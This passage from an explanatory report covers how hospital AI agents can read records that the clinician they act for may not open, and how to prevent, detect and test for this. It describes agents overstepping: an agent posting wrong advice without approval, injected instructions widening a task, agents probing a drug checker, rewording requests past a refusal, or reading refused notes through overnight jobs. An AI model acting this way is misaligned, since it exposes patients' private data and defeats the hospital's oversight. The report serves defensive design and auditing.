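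An agent can also contribute to a disclosure without exceeding its user's access. At Meta in March 2026, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question from a company forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and the resulting change temporarily let employees see sensitive data they weren't authorized to view, according to the AI Incident Database. Checking what data the agent read wouldn't have prevented this.

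### The intersection rule

A hospital can prevent many crossings by allowing an agent to do only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If U, S and T are those three sets of permissions at time t, the permitted actions are

P(t) = U(t) ∩ S(t) ∩ T(t)

When several agents take part, each one's permissions join the intersection, as in Tallam's chains. Applied to the discharge agent's four requests, the rule gives:

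| Request | Dr Osei's permissions (U) | Agent's permissions (S) | Task's permissions (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 2. Restricted note | No | Yes | Perhaps | Refuse |
| 3. Recheck at 02:00 | No user | Yes | Yes, if the hospital scheduled it | Undefined |
| 4. Staff-health query | No | Yes | No | Refuse |

U alone is enough to stop Requests 2 and 4. T also stops the agent from opening the chart of another patient on Dr Osei's ward. Opening that chart wouldn't be a crossing, but it has nothing to do with the discharge.

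#### Where the task's permissions come from

Hospitals have never set permissions for each task a clinician does, because no administrator could keep up. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that per-task permissions are practical for agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when it assigns the work. It can then give the agent only those credentials, so the agent can't misuse others.

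*Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends describing these permissions by their effects rather than by tool. For Dr Osei's request, "read this patient's results and draft a summary" is a better grant than "use the laboratory search tool", because the tool could return anyone's results.

The software should compute T before the agent reads any documents, because an instruction hidden in one of them could otherwise add the psychiatric history to the task. The software can also misjudge what a task needs. If it left out allergy records, the agent might draft an unsafe list of medicines, so the agent needs a way to report what it couldn't read.

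#### Keeping the rule in force

The hospital has to apply the rule each time the agent acts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for permission changes to interrupt agents partway through a long task, because a check at the start won't catch later changes. The hospital also has to apply the rule to saved notes and cached results, or the agent could get information from its memory after being denied access to it in the health record.

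Clicking "approve" shouldn't enlarge the intersection either. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system in which several authorities judge each action and the most restrictive verdict applies. A human review can satisfy a requirement for review, but it can't permit something that authorization has blocked. Dr Osei therefore couldn't make Request 2 acceptable by approving it, because she has no right to the note.

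### Where the rule is too strict

#### A drug-interaction checker

Suppose a psychiatrist has prescribed lithium to Dr Osei's patient, but the prescription is restricted and Dr Osei cannot see it. She is about to add ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to a dangerous level. A checker limited to the records she can see would find no problem. To protect the patient, the checker needs to read the restricted prescription and warn her.

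That read is formally a crossing, because the checker does it for her and she couldn't do it herself. The hospital can authorize it as an explicit exception. Operating systems have long allowed similar exceptions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the Unix mechanisms setuid and sudo, which raise a user's privileges only for a specific task.

The exception should belong to the checker, not the discharge agent. The agent would send the checker the patient's ID and the proposed drug, and receive a warning but never the prescription. The checker's code would determine what it reads and returns, so an instruction hidden in a letter couldn't make it return the patient's full list of medicines.

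Dr Osei would learn almost everything from a warning that reads "interacts with lithium", but much less from "speak to the pharmacist before prescribing". An agent could work out the prescription even from the vaguer message by trying fifty drugs in turn and noting which ones produced warnings. The checker could limit this by accepting only drugs that a clinician is about to order. A hospital still has to decide how much a warning may reveal, and it may reasonably choose to name the drug when the interaction is dangerous.

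#### Emergency access

Many record systems let a clinician open restricted notes in an emergency by giving a reason, which the hospital reviews later. The definition covers this case because it includes the time. If Dr Osei opens a note this way at 14:10, A(Dr Osei, read, note, 14:10) becomes 1, so if an agent then reads the note for her, the read is not a crossing.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that permissions in healthcare should adapt to risk, which supports having such a procedure. But Dr Osei, not the agent, should declare the emergency. If the agent could declare it, a model might get past a refusal by giving a plausible reason. The agent's own permissions and the task's would also need to cover the note, and the wider access should end when the emergency does. The original restriction would then need to apply again to anything the agent saved during the emergency.

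#### Work with no user

Request 3 has no originating user, so the formula has no U. Treating U as empty would block all overnight work. Leaving U out would give the agent everything that S and T allow, so T would matter much more. For the recheck, T could cover only the laboratory results of patients whose discharge is still pending.

Kaul and colleagues propose a standing delegation for agents that run periodically. It gives an agent limited authority that its owner can revoke, under policies that the system keeps up to date. A ward's clinical lead could issue this delegation for rechecks, so that a named person sets the limits even though nobody requests each read.

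Request 3 isn't a crossing, because the agent isn't acting for a user, but it could be used to get around the rule. An agent that was refused a restricted note at 14:02 might read it overnight as a platform action and include it in the morning summary. The hospital should therefore check the recipient's permissions again when they receive the output. If Dr Osei opens the summary at 08:00, it should contain only what she is allowed to see at that time.

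### ClinGuard's connectors and draft orders

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to hospital work such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. The language model can propose an action but cannot carry it out. Separate software, called a sentinel, checks the proposal in a fixed order, starting with its scope, privacy and inherited permissions. If the proposal passes every check, a connector carries it out with only the permissions that action needs.

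High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorized clinician signs them, so if a misled agent proposed a dangerous dose, the pharmacy wouldn't dispense it without a signature. However, requiring a signature doesn't prevent improper reads. An agent could draft an order using a note that Dr Osei can't open, and she would learn about the note from the draft she was asked to sign.

The evidence so far concerns a prototype that ran on past and synthetic patient records:

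| Part of the design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sentinel's checks | Caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in real past records |
| Connectors that write to a commercial health record | Specified but not built |
| Approval of a valid proposal | Never happened in 674 transactions |
| Clinician's signature | Check not exercised, because no proposal required one |
| Added delay | About 0.1 seconds at the median, in transactions that took about 25 seconds |

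All 674 transactions ended in revision, refusal or escalation to a person, partly because the records lacked documents that the rules required, such as a screening form for nursing-facility patients. The test therefore showed that the prototype could stop proposals, but not whether it could let good ones through.

The five faults that Wu and colleagues introduced were missing required documents, invented policy numbers, skipped steps, outdated patient data and unfinished work reported as complete. None of them tested whether an agent could read a record that its user couldn't.

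The connectors also depend on vendors. Wu and colleagues note that vendors of health record systems broadly support reading through standard interfaces but tightly restrict writing, so a hospital would have to negotiate access for each kind of action. The researchers plan a randomized trial at Duke Health. Wards would start with the system only drafting actions and later let it act with human sign-off. The main measures are how long placements take and how often staff have to redo work. To learn whether the agent reached records its user could not, Duke would also have to compare the agent's reads with what each clinician could open.

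## How can such crossings be detected?

The evidence of a crossing is usually spread over three logs. When the discharge agent opens the restricted note, the health record's log shows the note and the token, the authorization server's log shows whose authority the token carries, and the agent runtime's log shows who asked for the work. No single log shows that the agent opened something Dr Osei couldn't. The invoice example in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* ends with the same problem, because the payment service can authenticate its caller but can't determine that the agent has exceeded the authority the user gave it.

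### Joining the logs

The method takes each successful call by an agent and asks whether the originating user could have made it herself:

1. **Join the logs.** Match the downstream system's entry to the authorization server's record of the same token and the runtime's record of the same request.
2. **Recover the originating user.** Follow the runtime's task identifier back to the person who made the request. If the task record is missing, use the token's subject, provided it is a person.
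3. **Set aside calls with no user.** If no person turns up, put the call on a separate list and stop.
4. **Check for an account.** If the user had no account in that system at that time, flag a system-level crossing and stop.
5. **Ask what policy would have decided.** Put the user, action, record and time to the system's access rules, as if she had made the call. If the rules would have refused her, flag a record-level crossing.

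The hardest part is determining whether policy would have let Dr Osei make the call herself, because she never made it and no log contains the answer. If the health record system can't evaluate a hypothetical request, the hospital has to reconstruct the decision from her role, her ward and the note's restrictions. The agent's own permissions don't help answer the question, because the call's success already shows that something allowed it.

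The identifier used affects how precise the join is. If an agent reads forty results with one token, all forty entries have the same token ID. A request ID such as X-Request-Id identifies a single call, and a task identifier groups all the calls for one discharge.

The join can also reveal a mix-up between users. If the medication agent submits Dr Osei's token while working on a colleague's request, the token's subject and the task's requester will differ. The hospital should flag that mismatch even if both physicians were allowed to open the record.

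Suppose all four of the discharge agent's requests succeeded under its service identity. The tokens then name only the agent, and Dr Osei's name has to come from the runtime:

| Request | Originating user | Account in that system? | Would policy have allowed her? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory results | Dr Osei, through request-557 | Yes | Yes | No flag |
| 2. Restricted note | Dr Osei, through request-557 | Yes | No | Record-level crossing |
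| 3. Recheck at 02:00 | None, since recheck-204 is a scheduled job | Not applicable | Not applicable | Separate list |
| 4. Staff-health query | Dr Osei, through request-557 | No | Not needed | System-level crossing |

The separate list will contain both legitimate platform actions and calls whose user's identity was lost. The hospital can clear Request 3 by checking it against what the scheduled job is allowed to read. A call with no task record needs closer investigation because it may indicate stolen credentials. The hospital should also track the share of calls with no recoverable user. If that share rises from 2% to 20%, a fall in detected crossings may only mean that the method is checking fewer calls.

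### The cheapest test

A hospital can check whether a user had an account in a system long before it can reconstruct access decisions. The check requires the joined logs and a dated list of account holders for each system, but no one has to work out which notes are restricted or who was treating whom. For example, if thirty people have accounts in the staff-health system and an agent queries it on behalf of anyone else, that query is a crossing.

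The main difficulty is that people have different usernames in different systems. If Dr Osei had an account in the staff-health system under "osei-04417", a search for "dr.osei" would miss it and raise a false alarm. Matching on staff numbers rather than usernames avoids this.

The hospital can also look for likely crossings before any call takes place. BloodHound is a security tool that maps how someone could move from one account's permissions to another's. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes its extension to Entra's agents and warns that the identity that starts an agent may not be the one the agent acts as. A small hospital could do a rough version of this mapping in a spreadsheet, listing who can start each agent and which systems the agent can reach. Any system that the agent can reach but one of its users can't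 is a possible crossing, and that system's logs are the ones to join first.

### Checking live or afterwards

A gateway can run the same policy check before it forwards a call. This second authorization check is on the user instead of the caller, and it can stop Request 2 before the agent receives the note. It uses Dr Osei's current permissions, so the hospital doesn't need a history of them. The check adds a short delay to every call and a new point of failure. If the service that looks up permissions goes down, the hospital must either stop its agents or let their calls through unchecked.

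Checking logs doesn't delay the agent's calls, and it can cover systems that no gateway protects. But it finds a disclosure only after it has happened, and it needs the permissions that applied at the time of the call. Suppose Dr Osei moves from ward 4 to ward 6 at 15:00 and the check runs at midnight using her new permissions. It would wrongly flag a ward 4 chart that the agent read for her at 14:05 and miss a ward 6 chart it read for her at 14:10. The hospital therefore has to keep dated versions of its roles and access rules.

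Some problems appear only over several steps. *AIRGuard* (2026), a system that controls agents' authority while they run, records each action and its observed effect in a ledger, to catch an agent gaining authority from one step to the next before an irreversible effect leaves the runtime. If the runtime detected the access only after the agent had read the restricted note, it could still use such a ledger to keep the note out of Dr Osei's summary. The ledger covers only what the agent does through that runtime.

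I would expect most hospitals to want both checks.

Checking the logs can reveal calls that the gateway wrongly allowed, provided the check and the gateway use different data sources. If both rely on the same outdated list of ward assignments, the check will miss the calls that the gateway wrongly allowed because of that list.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

| Cause | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
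| Stale role data | False alarms and missed crossings | Keep dated roles and correct them from the staff rota |
| Emergency access | False alarms | Join the log of emergency declarations |
| Sanctioned exceptions | False alarms | List each exception by program, record type and purpose |
| Missing identifiers | Calls that the method can't check | Put them on the separate list and repair the logging |
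| Shared memory | Missed crossings | Log each retrieval from memory with the ID of its source |

Stale roles are hard to avoid in a teaching hospital. Residents and medical students can change departments as often as once a week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011).

Emergency access and sanctioned exceptions need narrow rules. An emergency declaration at 14:10 explains a read at 14:12 but not one at 14:02. Likewise, the drug-interaction checker's exemption shouldn't cover the discharge agent.

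Shared memory is the most serious gap, because only the runtime can log an agent's reuse of a saved note. If that log entry includes the original note's ID and the current user, the hospital can check the retrieval against the same policy as a fresh read.

The method also finds few crossings where permissions are very broad. Fabbri and LeFevre observe that hospitals typically let many more people open a record than have a reason to, because an overly strict rule can interfere with care. If Dr Osei may open every chart in the hospital, her agent can open any of them without a crossing. A low count of crossings in such a hospital is therefore weak evidence that the agent opened only what her patients' care required.

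### How false alarms swamp rare crossings

Suppose a hospital's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 20 are crossings, and the method catches 19 of them. How useful its alerts are depends mostly on how often it flags the other 99,980 calls by mistake:

| | False-alarm rate of 0.5% | False-alarm rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings caught | 19 | 19 |
| False alarms | About 500 | About 20 |
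| Share of alerts that are crossings (precision) | 19 ÷ 519, or 3.7% | 19 ÷ 39, or 49% |
| Review time at five minutes an alert | 43 hours a day | 3¼ hours a day |

At the higher rate, the hospital would need five or six people to review alerts full time, and more than 96% of those alerts would be false. Catching the twentieth crossing would raise precision only to 3.8%, so the hospital gains far more by removing false alarms.

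Clearing the 500 false alarms may be easier than it sounds, because they tend to come in batches. One unlisted exception for the drug checker could produce 300 of them, and one late update to the residents' rota could produce another 100. Grouping alerts by agent, record type and role would let a reviewer clear each batch with one correction.

### Three investigations of Entra agents

Graeber's 2026 investigations for Red Canary give a practical test of the joining step. They cover the three ways an agent can work in Microsoft Entra:

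| How the agent worked | Suspicious action | Logs joined | Matched by |
|---|---|---|---|
| As itself | Added a password to another blueprint | Audit, Graph activity, sign-in | Agent's ID and time, then token ID |
| Through its own user account | Posted a link in Teams | Teams, Graph activity, sign-in | Message ID, then token ID |
| On behalf of a person | Sent an email about an invoice | Exchange, Graph activity, sign-in | Token ID and request ID |

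When the agent worked under its own identity, the audit log showed the new password but not where the request came from. The Graph log recorded the IP address and the role that had permitted the change. The sign-in log showed that the agent belonged to a development blueprint, although the password was added to a production one. None of these entries named a person, so the method would put the call on the separate list. Graeber's next steps were to ask the agent's sponsor or owner what it was for, find out who had assigned it the role, and check whether anyone had used the new password.

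The Teams case began when a recipient reported the message. The report included the message's ID, which led to the link and to a sender with an ordinary-looking username. The Teams log also gave an IP address, but it belonged to Microsoft. Graeber followed the token ID to find the request's real source address and learned that the "user" was an agent's account, and which agent identity was behind it. Again, the join identified nothing beyond the agent. An investigator who stopped at the Teams log could have spent a long time looking for a human colleague.

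Only the email case could be traced to a person. The Exchange and Graph entries shared a request ID as well as a token ID, so Graeber could match the exact call. A separate audit entry, from about 21 minutes before the email, recorded the consent that let the agent act for that person. In this arrangement, Entra gives the agent only the permissions that both the agent and the user have. The email probably wasn't a crossing, even though it looked suspicious, because the user could have sent it.

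Graeber staged all three cases in a test environment, so they don't show how often an analyst would succeed among 100,000 real calls. They also establish only who acted and how, so a hospital would still have to check whether its policy allowed the user that access.

It would also have to collect all four of Entra's sign-in logs. Microsoft says agents' sign-ins can appear in any of them, so a join that leaves one out will lose some of the agents' calls.

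### Research on improper access by staff

Researchers began looking for improper access to health records long before hospitals had agents. Most ask whether an access had a good reason or looked unusual, rather than whether policy allowed it.

#### Finding a reason for each access

Fabbri and LeFevre tried to explain each entry in a hospital's access log using data elsewhere in the hospital's database. An explanation is a chain of records that connects the patient to the person who opened the chart. For example, the patient had an appointment with Dr Dave, and Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, so Nurse Nick had a reason to open the chart.

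One study tested whether simple reasons could explain why users opened patients' records. It used a week of access logs from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Four reasons explained 90% of the accesses: an appointment, a visit, a document the user had written, or an earlier access by the same user. Most of the explained accesses were repeat accesses. When a user opened a chart for the first time, the other three reasons explained only 11% of cases, largely because appointments list the doctor and not the nurses.

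To fill the gap, Fabbri and LeFevre grouped staff who tended to open the same charts, and treated a patient's appointment with one member as a reason for the others to open that patient's chart. With these groups, they could explain over 94% of accesses on the last day of the week.

If the same share held all week, up to 270,000 accesses could still be unexplained. Many would be innocent, such as those by nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital and whose visits the data didn't record. The 94% may also include some improper accesses, because the method counts a snoop's first look at a chart as an explanation for every later one. To measure how often the method explained accesses it shouldn't, the researchers added fake ones that paired staff and patients at random. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology data to the method, precision fell from about 93% to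 66% for one level of grouping. A real snoop who opens a colleague's chart on the next ward would be harder to tell from a legitimate user than these random pairs.

Explanations could work better for agents than for people, because an agent's task begins with a recorded request. If request-557 is for one patient's discharge, it explains reads of that patient's results and nobody else's. But each explanation has to link the access to Dr Osei, not just to the agent. If the software treated "discharge-agent" as the user, the agent would soon have opened most charts, and repeat access would then explain almost any read.

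The explanation test and the crossing test also catch different things:

| What the agent reads for Dr Osei | Crossing test | Explanation test |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted note about her own patient | Flag | Explained, because she is treating the patient |
| A neighbour's results, which she is allowed to open | No flag | No explanation |

A hospital with broad permissions needs the explanation test more, since nearly everything its agents do will pass the crossing test.

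#### Learning from known violations

Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, borrowed a technique that online shops use to recommend products. Their model scores how suspicious it is for user u to open patient p's record:

score = f(w·φ + α(u)·β(p) + γ(u) + δ(p) + μ)

Here φ holds known facts about the access, such as whether the user and patient share a surname, and w holds each fact's weight. The model learns γ and δ, which represent how often a user or patient appears in violations, and α and β, which capture patterns in particular pairings. μ is a general baseline, and f turns the total into a prediction.

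The data came from two Boston hospitals, which logged 34.1 million accesses in six months of 2009. Security experts had labelled only 1,504 of them, with about one violation for every seven safe accesses. The model improved significantly on earlier methods, but the labels were flawed because the experts had picked out suspicious users and then sampled their accesses, so each user's accesses were either all violations or all safe. A model given the users' identities could have scored perfectly by memorising which users had committed violations. Menon and colleagues therefore had to remove the individual identifiers and work with groups of similar users and patients.

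Crossings should be easier to label, because the access rules can usually show whether Dr Osei was allowed to open a note, whereas an expert has to judge whether a nurse had a good reason to open a chart. If physicians share an agent, a profile of "discharge-agent" would blend the habits of everyone who uses it, so the model should profile the originating user instead.

#### Looking for unusual behaviour

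Anomaly detection needs no labelled violations. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to compress each log entry into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The network rebuilds ordinary entries well, so a large error suggests that an entry is unusual.

On 2,000 test entries with 113 anomalies, the network caught 94% of the anomalies, and 92% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply about nine false alarms among 1,887 ordinary entries, or roughly 0.5%. The higher false-alarm rate in the worked example was the same, but fewer than 4% of the alerts there were crossings. The share of correct alerts was much higher in the study because one entry in 18 was an anomaly, compared with one call in 5,000 at the imagined hospital.

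The threshold Iqbal and colleagues used could make matters worse. They flagged entries whose error exceeded that of 95% of the training data. A hospital that trained the network on its own log of mostly ordinary calls and used the same threshold would flag about 5% of calls, or 5,000 a day.

The test data were also synthetic. The researchers created anomalies by, for example, moving users to unrelated departments or adding 10 to 50 records to their usual count, and the network found anomalies of the kind they had designed. Privacy rules make real logs hard to obtain, and *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* also relied on simulated ones. Even real logs often lack the context needed to interpret an access, as *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. A task identifier would supply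 some of that context for agents.

Microsoft describes an anomaly detection feature in Entra that learns each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. This could help catch a stolen credential or an agent that suddenly opens thousands of charts, but it is poorly suited to detecting routine crossings. If the discharge agent opens restricted notes every day, properly for psychiatrists and improperly for everyone else, opening one is normal activity for that agent even when the user isn't allowed to see the note.

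### Testing the boundary on purpose

A hospital doesn't have to wait for a crossing. It can create a fictional patient with a restricted note, a test physician with the same permissions as Dr Osei, and a test psychiatrist who may read the note, and then try the following:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The physician tries to open the note directly | The health record refuses |
| The agent requests the note for the physician | The health record refuses |
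| The psychiatrist opens the note directly, then through the agent | Both attempts succeed |
| The agent queries the staff-health system for the physician | The staff-health system refuses |
| The physician asks the agent about the patient after the psychiatrist has used it | The answer contains nothing from the note |

The direct attempt comes first to confirm that the system enforcing the rule refuses an ordinary physician. If it grants her access, the permissions are wrong, and the agent's result would mean little.

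The psychiatrist's test matters because an agent that could read nothing would pass all the others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) likewise tests a capability boundary in both directions and passes a configuration only when every check holds.

The tester has to check that the refusal comes from the health record. A model may decline to look for the note and then agree when someone words the request differently. It's safer to bypass the model and send the call directly, using the credentials the runtime would use for the physician. The tester should also confirm that no note came back, because a gateway can log "denied" without blocking anything. Jarmak similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from a gate that controls what happens next.

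To test shared memory, the hospital can put an invented fact in the restricted note, such as the name of a pet tortoise. If that fact appears in the physician's summary, the agent has carried information from one user to another. A fact works better than an exact phrase because the model may reword the note.

The hospital should repeat these tests whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or permissions. It can also use the fictional patient to test the detection method, by allowing some crossings in a test copy of the health record and counting how many the method flags. This is one of the few ways to learn how many crossings the method misses, since nobody knows the true number in the live log. The hospital needs to plant a fairly large number of crossings to get a useful estimate. If the method flagged 19 of 20, its true detection rate for crossings of that kind could still be anywhere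 from about 75% to nearly 100%.
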